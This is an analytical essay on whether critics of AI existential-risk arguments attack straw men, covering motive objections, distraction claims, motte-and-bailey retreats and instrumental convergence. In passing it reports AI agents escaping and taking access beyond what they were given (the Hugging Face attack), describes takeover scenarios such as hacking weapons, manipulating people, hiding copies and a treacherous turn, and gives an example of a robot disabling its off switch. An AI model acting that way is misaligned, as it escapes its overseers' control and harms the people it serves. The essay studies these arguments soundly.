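A proponent who answers only the 2025 essay risks missing Kapoor and Narayanan's current position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human institutions to set the pace of change. But they say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and they want better evidence about whether AI will soon improve itself.

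## Are objections about motives and distraction straw men?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and defends counting arguments, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent.

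Many of the critics who responded asked who was giving the warnings, what those people stood to gain, and which other problems the public was ignoring in the meantime, rather than whether AI systems will have dangerous goals. Such an objection can be a straw man only if it attributes a claim to somebody, and often it doesn't. It may still be a bad objection, but the reason it is bad depends on what the critic is attacking.

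| Objection | Target | What follows if it is true | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warnings help AI companies | The speakers' credibility | Their word is weaker evidence | Appeal to motive |
| The warnings come from an odd subculture | The speakers' credibility | Many voices may amount to a few independent ones | Irrelevance |
| Talk of extinction draws attention from present harms | A priority or policy | People should talk about extinction less | An untested factual claim |
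| People will have chances to stop a dangerous AI | The argument itself | Catastrophe is less likely | Assuming that people will notice and act |

### Warnings as advertising

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth so much need to be selling something immensely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. Such a technology would also seem able to handle everyday tasks like answering email. He says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and that the risk could also be real. He does not misstate the case for AI risk or claim to refute it.

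Others are more suspicious. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) writes of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" and mentions that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. The tech critic Paris Marx doubts that the industry's claims are trustworthy.

Doubts about a speaker are relevant when the speaker asks to be believed. Coxon offered insiders' beliefs as evidence when he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill us all by the end of the decade. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the insiders are honest and well placed to know. Coxon was at Anthropic only briefly, which limits what he could have learned there, but this matters less now that Hubinger has agreed with him.

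Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance and thinks insiders are three times as likely to warn of it if the danger is real as if it isn't. Hearing a warning changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25 percent chance. If the reader then learns that insiders would have given the warning either way, because it sells products, the estimate should go back to 10 percent but no lower, because a self-serving warning isn't evidence of safety. The reasons for the four premises would be just as good if Bostrom or anyone else giving them owned shares in AI companies, because anybody can check them.

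In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) similarly recommends that people deciding what to do about a risk ignore attacks on the motives of those who warn of it, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice. He was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that compared talk of AI doom to "a magician's sleight of hand" that served technology companies. If *Nature* meant this as a reason to think the danger unreal, it was an appeal to motive.

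Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three versions of the accusation: that companies are hyping their products, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He calls them all "clearly false". In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company.

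This is strong evidence against a plot, but it doesn't answer Serazio, because a sincere warning can also sell a product. Early belief in the danger doesn't rule out bias either, since people who have always expected AI to be immensely powerful are the most likely to start AI companies. The newsletter Big Technology answers Serazio more directly, arguing that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure", because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public. None of these writers has measured whether the warnings raise sales or investment.

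Arguments from motive can also be turned against critics. Alexander mentions that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interests should discount LeCun's reassurances too. Some critics of the industry have another objection to arguing this way. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, who blame AI for job losses and political repression, worry that dismissing things as hype "falls woefully short" of explaining what is going on.

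Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, is a mixed case. Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it, but he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He also summarises Bostrom's argument and disputes premise 2, writing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers who say a model has a "goal" are describing a regularity in its output, and that proponents then treat this regularity as a cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

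That objection addresses the argument proponents actually make, and it deserves an answer. Proponents can say that finding intermediate goals is an ordinary part of planning, even for a chess program. Seymour could reply that regular behaviour in tests is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere, and the dispute would then be about training. But he also calls the scenario a fantasy of "malevolent" superintelligence, right after describing a version without malice.

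### "A very, very strange niche community"

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* uses this phrase for the AI researchers who compare their personal estimates of the chance of extinction, and likens their discussions to late-night talk in a student dormitory. A strange community can still be right about whether AI is dangerous. But if its members learned their estimates from one another, their opinions should not be counted as independent evidence.

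The article also reports a better criticism from Marcus, that most of these insiders know very little about the fields where they expect the catastrophe to begin. This criticism is relevant to premise 4. If the feared weapon is a virus, for example, biologists can say how hard it would be to make and spread. The article warns critics not to assume that the researchers are "just trying to scare us". Marcus thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but found his account of the companies "plausible".

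A writer in Prospect complains that journalists assume the people who make AI know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on the need for "many different kinds of expertise". This is a good reason to interview more people. The writer also says that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". But someone who wants to know whether Hubinger's 10 percent is too high has to discuss the number.

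Such numbers are bound to be rough. Price gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Nobody had results from large trials, but it still mattered which group was closer.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

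The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objects to both the motives and the priorities of people who warn about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues report that she regards the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. One can object to the priorities without questioning anyone's motives, and critics who grant that proponents are sincere have made that objection more carefully.

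In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues respond to a public statement signed by many leading AI scientists. The statement said that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and colleagues quote this accurately and reject it. They think some research on extinction should continue but that the subject doesn't deserve such high priority.

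Their reason is that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from each other about what matters. Measures to prevent extinction may also hinder other aims. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, might help contain a dangerous system, but it might also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

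This is a policy objection, and it could be right even if the four premises were true. But Richards and colleagues also say that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms while "the converse is not true". Their own reasoning doesn't support this. If parliamentary time is scarce, a law about facial recognition uses it up just as a law about superintelligence does.

Limited attention doesn't guarantee that concern about extinction will crowd out concern about present harms. Suppose people give AI's dangers 100 units of attention, 20 for extinction and 80 for present harms. If extinction rises to 50 and the total stays the same, present harms fall to 50. But if alarm about extinction also raises the total to 150, present harms get 100. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, makes this point in general terms and concludes that we need evidence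 to know which happens.

Swoboda and colleagues examine some of that evidence. They reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that discussing extinction has the four effects below, and the second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Their reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
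| Executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation | Their existing power explains this, and other industries, such as tobacco, usually play risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | There is little evidence of this, and companies also respond to present failures, as Google did when its image generator gave biased results |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk |

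In reply to the second premise, they argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, though they accept that there may be some distraction. Their judgment that the argument is "largely unsupported" is fair to critics who state the effect as a fact, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. Having no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment is different from having evidence that it didn't, and one governor's decisions can't show how politicians in general behave. Their first premise also leaves out the limits on attention, the main reason Richards and colleagues give.

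### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments on whether such narratives distract ordinary readers. The experiments took place in 2024 and involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

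Participants in the studies rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. Instead, they rose on the same scale by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests.

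One result does look like distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if all of them were false, three or four would probably have passed the uncorrected threshold by luck. Given that, and since the larger third study found no reliable difference, it is reasonable not to make much of this result.

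The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. They don't test the mechanism that Richards and colleagues describe, because participants can rate every harm nine out of ten without having to choose between them, as a parliament must when it can't pass every bill. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

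Some proponents have made stronger claims than Hoes herself. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Hoes checked the claim about distraction and it "simply is not true". In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Human frailty and chances to intervene

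The second argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct holds that the real danger comes from people:

1. AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or lack of foresight.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. So people can reduce the threat in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
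5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover.

Proponents could accept something close to the first premise, since Bostrom's paperclip machine begins with a programming mistake. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a possible exception, in which several research teams each act responsibly but produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender of the premise could call the lack of coordination a human failing too. But if every accident with technology counts as a human failing, we learn from the premise only that we should avoid mistakes.

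The second premise assumes that people can overcome their failings well enough, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt. They point out that leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the risk that some of them must be badly wrong. They find the fourth premise plausible. The fifth is the weakest, because people can't find out which failings would let an AI take over without studying how it might do so.

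The third argument's first premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. The second premise lists five: people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The third premise is that people could intervene at any checkpoint they reach, and the argument concludes that they can prevent the catastrophe. In the shortest version, Pinker tells anyone worried about a doomsday computer, "don't build one."

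This argument engages with the case for AI risk, and proponents agree with part of it, since a ban on superintelligence would be an attempt to stop the threat at the first checkpoint. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and hide copies of itself. Their reply relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It is less convincing about the weaker systems that would probably come first, because those systems might try the same things and get caught.

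At the first checkpoint, people would need to recognise that a system was dangerous and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about this too. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months, and none of the leading companies did. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that people could prevent the catastrophe, which doesn't mean they would.

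Swoboda and colleagues say that they aren't attributing these premises to anyone they cite, and that interpreting individual critics accurately isn't their main concern. This protects them from the charge of attacking a straw man, but it also means that refuting the reconstructions doesn't refute any particular critic. For example, they cite Richards and colleagues' Noema essay for the checkpoints, but the essay uses checkpoints mainly as signs that the risk has become serious enough to prioritise. The doubt about whether people would recognise the danger does apply to the essay, but the rest of the reply applies less directly.

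One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. Readers may want to know this, but it doesn't refute the paper, just as Amodei's shares don't refute his warnings.

### When these objections do misrepresent proponents

The distraction objection becomes a straw man if the critic claims that proponents deny present harms, then treats the existence of those harms as a refutation. Richards and colleagues avoid this by acknowledging that people who call for action on extinction also call for action on more immediate risks. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* is less careful. After listing wasted resources, lost jobs and growing inequality, the columnist writes that "no-one really cares about any of that". This could refer to proponents, politicians or the public, but many proponents do care.

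Häggström describes a more serious case. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI much smarter than humans would threaten humanity more seriously than biased AI does, but he added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination were already happening and "need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Émile Torres quoted him without that addition. The shortened quotation makes it easy to think that Hinton dismisses discrimination, and a critic who replied that discrimination is urgent would be repeating his own point. A critic who disagrees with how Hinton ranks the two threats can quote the whole sentence, since it includes the ranking. Häggström calls the cut "malicious", but the omission alone doesn't show the motive for it.

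The Noema essay says that discussions of AI risk often assume that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. It replies that the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction long before humans existed. Some proponents do talk like this, and Hinton has spoken of AI replacing us as the "apex intelligence". But the standard argument relies on instrumental convergence, which the plant example doesn't affect.

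The essay also compares the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent doesn't need an infinite loss to make that case, because a 1 percent chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Price likewise replies that the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The comparison is fairer when applied to anyone who thinks that any chance at all is too high, which is how the TechCentral columnist summarises Coxon's view. Richards and colleagues also give separate reasons for thinking the probability is very low, including AI's dependence on people for power and chips.

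Proponents question their opponents' motives as well. Häggström thinks AI ethicists rarely give good arguments against the risk, so he looks for psychological explanations of why they dismiss it. He suggests that they may have joked about the Terminator films so often that they have come to believe the subject is silly, or that their politics may make it hard for them to imagine a disaster that strikes the privileged and the marginalised alike. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay, and he first argues that the risk is real. But even if he is right, their psychology, like Amodei's finances, has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

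## When does the charge evade criticism?

A proponent who says "that's a straw man" may be correcting a misreading or avoiding an objection. Lewiński gives the example of a job applicant who boasts of "a number of books". When the committee expresses doubts, he replies "please don't twist my words around", and only then explains which books he was counting. Even if he misrepresented nothing, he presumably wanted the committee to imagine many published books, and he defended a less impressive claim once someone had looked for them.

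### The motte and the bailey

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this kind of move to defending a medieval castle. The bailey is the land around the castle, which is pleasant to live on but hard to defend. The motte is a mound with a stone tower, which is dark and damp but safe. People retreat to the tower when attackers come and return to the land when the attackers give up. In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker advances a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. Shackel's example is "morality is socially constructed". The modest claim is that society shapes our beliefs about right and wrong, and the bold one is that there is no such thing as right and wrong.

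The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman added in 2010 that a skilled pseudoscientist can use this ambiguity to accuse critics of misrepresentation. Applied to AI, the accusation might concern two claims about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means:

- Bold: almost any sufficiently capable AI system will try to gain power over people, so building one will probably end in catastrophe.
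- Modest: power would help with a wide range of goals, so many possible agents would have some reason to seek it.

Suppose a proponent uses the bold claim to argue for a ban. A critic objects that nobody has shown that real systems will try to gain power over people. The proponent calls this a straw man, because instrumental convergence is only the claim that power is useful. A week later the same proponent tells a legislator that AI systems will try to take control. The critic had described the proponent's claim correctly, so the mismatch condition fails. The modest claim also provides too little support for the ban.

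*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, similarly complains that in policy, the speculative assumption that very advanced AI will exist "becomes the given assumption" and then constrains every other choice. That would be a serious fault, but planning for something doesn't require treating it as certain. People insure houses that will probably never burn down. A reader can test a policy argument by restating the assumption as a possibility and checking whether the argument still works.

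Critics can misuse the motte-and-bailey accusation too. Randy Allen Harris, a professor of rhetoric, objected in response to an early version of Shackel's paper that such accusations can distort an opponent's position. A critic can easily do this by taking the bold claim from one proponent and the modest claim from another, then accusing both of retreating.

### One term, several strengths

Some people who take instrumental convergence seriously describe it in much the same way as its critics do. *Against Instrumental Convergence* attacks the idea that "every sufficiently intelligent agent" would protect itself or acquire resources. That seems exaggerated next to the reference article *Instrumental convergence*, which says that widely different goals *can* lead to very similar strategies. But Clark, who joined an online seminar on alignment to understand the arguments better, writes in *Instrumental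 Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that "almost any sufficiently capable, goal-directed AI system will converge" on the same few aims. A ChatGPT reply he quotes is more careful, saying only that harmless objectives can create incentives to pursue such aims "under some assumptions".

The EA Forum's glossary entry *Instrumental convergence thesis* states the thesis in both a weaker and a stronger form. It defines the thesis as a "hypothesised overlap" in the goals of "a broad class" of advanced systems, but the next sentence mentions goals towards which "all intelligent agents would converge", so a critic could accurately quote either version.

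*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, by a researcher who wrote a doctorate on the subject, quotes the view that instrumental convergence is a fact about "the space of possible plans" and not about AI psychology. It replies that predicting bad outcomes also requires a view about how AI systems choose among plans. For example, suppose that 1,000 plans would reliably let a robot fetch coffee, and 600 of them involve disabling its off switch. A robot that picks one of the 1,000 at random will disable the switch 60 percent of the time. A robot that has learned to imitate human waiters may never do so, even though the same plans are available to it.

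A bold claim can also come with explicit conditions. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that, "under certain assumptions", advanced AI systems are likely to seek power dangerously. A critic can then attack those assumptions, and nobody has to guess which version of the claim is under discussion.

### Did proponents once predict malice?

*Consciousness Still Matters*, a November 2026 essay in the online magazine The Hinternet, accuses proponents such as Yudkowsky and Soares of "something at least close to a motte-and-bailey retreat". It says they used to predict that AI systems would develop malign intentions, which only something with real intentions can have, but in "just the past two years or so" have begun to insist that such intentions are irrelevant.

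Older texts don't support this history. The idea that a machine could destroy us without malice is more than twenty years old. Bostrom's paperclip machine of 2003 bears nobody any ill will. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* cites a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and a 2012 paper by Bostrom for the claim that agents with many different goals will pursue power. In 2014 Bostrom called existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, and Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* traces that conclusion to instrumental convergence too. Russell told LeCun in 2019 that the coffee robot needed no hatred to do harm.

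The essay also concedes that Yudkowsky "has never been a hype-man for the imminent awakening of the machines". To show that he retreated, it would need to cite an earlier text in which he held the position he supposedly abandoned.

The essay's other objection doesn't depend on the history. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." They are entitled to use "want" in a minimal sense. But the essay argues that whether AI becomes conscious affects what we should predict, and that much of their reasoning makes sense only if AI becomes conscious.

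The objection about consciousness is meant to draw out an implication, and it needs the further premise that only a conscious system could form its own plans for the distant future. If that premise were true and AI systems were never conscious, premise 2 of the standard argument would fail in the form the argument needs. Proponents would have to show that the further premise is false. Repeating that they never predicted consciousness wouldn't be an answer, because the objection doesn't depend on their having predicted it. Stockfish is good evidence that planning within a game doesn't require consciousness, but it is much weaker evidence about aims that reach decades ahead.

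The way proponents write also invites this objection. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a September 2026 post marking their book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe OpenAI's escaped agents as investigating "their own mortality" and taking "self-sacrificial action". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says critics have "seized upon that language" to dismiss alarming claims about such agents. The article is itself sceptical about machine consciousness, but says software doesn't need to be self-aware to do terrible damage.

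Readers can test such passages by rewriting them without the words that describe mental states. "Investigated their own mortality" might become "gathered information about when they would stop running". If the plain version supports the same conclusion, the vivid one is a matter of style. But if the passage alarms readers only because they imagine that the agents feared death, the writer benefits from a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't need.

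### Is the term too vague to be wrong?

The blogger Arepo, who had earlier criticised the orthogonality thesis, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) that people have defined instrumental convergence so loosely that the thesis may never have yielded a meaningful prediction. Arepo suspects that no definition could fix this. On the interpretation Arepo considers best, the instrumental convergence thesis is a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Arepo thinks people in AI safety rely on it anyway, including when they explain the attack on Hugging Face, and wants them to replace it with something better grounded.

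If the complaint is right, a critic could never refute the thesis, because its defenders could always say it means something else. TurnTrout partly supports the complaint as it applies to past debate, calling the 2019 argument between LeCun and Russell "pre-theoretic" and saying it suffered from a "lack of formal grounding".

But several philosophers have since found enough content in the thesis to argue that parts of it are false. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by the journal Philosophical Studies, argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is one of the five items on Bostrom's 2012 list.

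Gallow uses decision theory to ask what would happen if an agent's basic desires were chosen at random. Rationality would still bias such an agent towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or keep more options open for later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list and concludes that these results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

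So "incoherent" is too strong. But these replies don't help proponents much, because a precise version of the thesis seems to support a weaker conclusion than the vague one did. A proponent could correctly answer that training doesn't produce desires at random, but then the case for danger depends on what training does.

A loose idea can still be useful. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of finding a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that somebody had designed it for a purpose, even if we didn't know which one, because such cables would serve many purposes. This inference is reasonable, but we couldn't use it to predict what the machine would do next.

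The Hugging Face attack shows why it helps to say which version one means.

| Claim | What would count against it | What the attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Extra access would help with many goals | Most goals turn out to need no more than an agent already has | Very little, since few people doubt the claim |
| Capable agents will often take access nobody gave them if it helps with a task | Agents usually stay within their limits when breaking them would help | One striking case in favour |
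| Capable agents will usually try to gain lasting control over people | Agents usually give up what they have gained once the task is over | Almost nothing |

Paul Christiano, who leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, discussed the attack in a series of public lectures. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He openly says that it lacked two important steps, because the agents neither saw humans as obstacles to overcome nor aimed to take over completely. Someone who instead cites the attack as proof that AI systems will seek control over us has moved from the second row of the table to the third.

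### How the arguments shifted

Proponents' arguments have changed over time, and a critic could mistake some of these changes for evasions. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) begins with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, the book combines misalignment as the source of the danger, a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and the conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

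The book's argument depends on the sudden jump. It allows a single system to get so far ahead that no rival can stop it. It also makes it more plausible that a system could behave well until it is strong enough to win (a "treacherous turn"). If progress were gradual, weaker systems would probably try to deceive people first and fail, and developers could learn from their failures.

Adamczewski writes that Christiano and Grace still worried about misalignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argued that if people used misaligned systems throughout the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence, though they took no firm position on whether this was an "existential risk". According to a summary in the discussion of his essay, a sudden takeover depends on the gap between the leading AI and all the others, while gradual loss of control depends on the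 gap between AI and people. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value.

An objection can work well against one version of the argument and less well against another. "Progress will be gradual, so we'll fix the problems as they appear" seriously weakens the 2014 argument. It weakens Christiano and Grace's argument less, because people may notice a fault, find it hard to fix, and keep using the system anyway because it is useful. Grace can fairly say that her argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, but she can't say that critics made up the idea of one.

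Commenters on the essay thought its history was too simple. One pointed out that some people were surely worrying about misuse in 2010, but fewer of them belonged to the community Adamczewski describes. Another suspected that many people motivated by the possibility of a sudden jump thought it fairly unlikely but still worth preparing for. Refuting the claim that a jump is probable wouldn't answer them.

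There is nothing wrong with changing an argument after criticism if the person admits it. Bensinger did this by putting a correction at the top of his reply to MacAskill. Similarly, an Effective Altruism Forum post openly asks why longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, now worry less about extinction and more about dangers such as extreme concentrations of power. The post suggests that one reason is that alignment looks more promising, but that the reasons may also be partly sociological.

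A new argument doesn't show that the old one was wrong, but a person who drops an argument should reconsider any probability they based on it. If someone put the risk at 30 percent mainly because they expected a sudden jump, and no longer expects one, they should lower the estimate or say what now supports it. Otherwise a critic can reasonably suspect that they reached the conclusion before they had an argument for it. Adamczewski found that it wasn't always clear which argument motivated people, and asked them to say which one did, partly to avoid misunderstandings with sceptics.

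The bold and modest claims often belong to different people, so nobody has retreated from one to the other. Together, they can still have the same effect as a motte-and-bailey. Campaigners might tell the public that AI will seek power, for example, while researchers tell critics that the thesis is only about what would be useful to it. The researchers can avoid this by correcting the campaigners as readily as they correct the critics. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge the argument's limits in their own work, accepting that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state that seeks power may still care a little about people in other states.

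Critics should also make some allowance for slogans. A title has no room for qualifications, so a critic should read the case it summarises. But this defends a slogan only if the longer text is more cautious. Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean their title literally, so a critic may hold them to it. Arepo's title calls instrumental convergence incoherent, but the post qualifies this with "perhaps" and "I suspect". A proponent who refuted only the title would leave the more careful claim unanswered.

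### What the person making the charge owes

Saying that a critic has attacked a straw man is an accusation, and whoever makes it has to support it. The four conditions determine what that support should include:

1. The words misread. Quoting the critic's restatement beside the passage it is meant to restate establishes attribution. The critic's conclusion should be there too, since the charge also requires overreach.
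2. The correct claim, stated clearly enough for somebody to disagree with it. This establishes the mismatch.
3. The reason the objection fails against the correct claim. This establishes dependence.

"That's a straw man, read the literature" provides none of these. Lewiński's applicant does better, because he repeats the words at issue and says what he was counting. But he doesn't explain why the committee's objection fails, and it still seems good, since most of his extra books are co-authored or unpublished. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* comes closer to providing all three. It quotes Pinker's passage about "perfect omniscience", states Alexander's own claim that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence, and gives evidence against the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity.

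A proponent who corrects a critic's version of their claim is also committed to the corrected version. Suppose a proponent gives each of the four premises a 95 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, so the chance that all four are true is about 81 percent. A critic attacks the third premise, and the proponent replies that they only ever meant it had a 50 percent chance. The chance that all four are true then falls to about 43 percent, and the proponent must also use that lower figure when arguing for a policy.

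It is unreasonable to expect a proponent to reply fully to every hostile post, but they can publish one careful statement and refer critics to it. If the statement is dated and nobody edits it without saying so, readers can also compare what the proponent said before and after the criticism.

| Before the criticism | After the criticism | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Modest claim | Same modest claim | The critic misread it, and the proponent is correcting them |
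| Bold claim | Modest claim, with an admission that it is new | Open revision |
| Bold claim | Modest claim, "as I have always said" | Concealed retreat |
| Bold claim | Modest claim to critics, bold claim again to everyone else | Motte-and-bailey |

Bostrom belongs in the first row of the table on the question of malice, based on the dated texts. Barnett's dispute with MIRI is harder to place, because the older writings can be read in more than one way on how hard it would be to specify human values. The table can't resolve a case if the earlier statement was ambiguous.

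Even a dated statement may be difficult to test. Christiano's November 2026 lectures contain three claims that differ in how easily they can be tested. He expects AI's abilities to improve much faster within the next year or two, which could plainly turn out to be false. He also says that an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Because he says only that this could happen, a 2027 without such an attempt wouldn't prove him wrong. Finally, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If companies slow down and no takeover happens, a critic who calls this a failed prediction would be ignoring its condition. But if they race ahead and there is still no takeover, Christiano can't say he only meant that AI was worth being careful about.

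Some people who take the danger seriously would rather give up the bold claims. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that arguments for extinction often assume "way, way too much", leave their assumptions unstated, and end up "not even unfalsifiable". Its own argument assumes as little as possible. A proponent who takes this approach will rarely need to accuse anyone of attacking a straw man, but will need further arguments to justify anything as drastic as a worldwide ban.

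## Does misunderstanding explain the disagreement?

If critics mostly attack an argument nobody made, explaining the real one should change at least some of their minds. But people can reject the case for long-term AI risk because they have never come across it, misunderstand it, or understand it but think a premise is false. Only those who misunderstand it are likely to attack a straw man. A machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence and says nothing about it hasn't misrepresented anyone.

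### What do AI experts know about the argument?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 people who responded, about 10 percent, rated how well they knew various ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Most knew little about instrumental convergence. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.)

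People who knew the idea also tended to worry more. Of those familiar with it, 29 percent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they differ in their exposure to safety arguments. The survey can't show this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

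Safety researchers, who need the vocabulary for their jobs, could alone produce most of the correlation. They made up 9 percent of the sample, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.13 for the whole sample. If they knew the term two standard deviations better than everyone else, the gap between the two groups would create a correlation of about −0.24, even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among the others.

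Critics could also reverse Field's reasoning and suggest that people worry because they don't know how AI works, since the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with some technical ideas in machine learning. A correlation isn't enough to establish either explanation.

Experts may also know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14 percent therefore accepted something close to the thesis without knowing much about it under that name.

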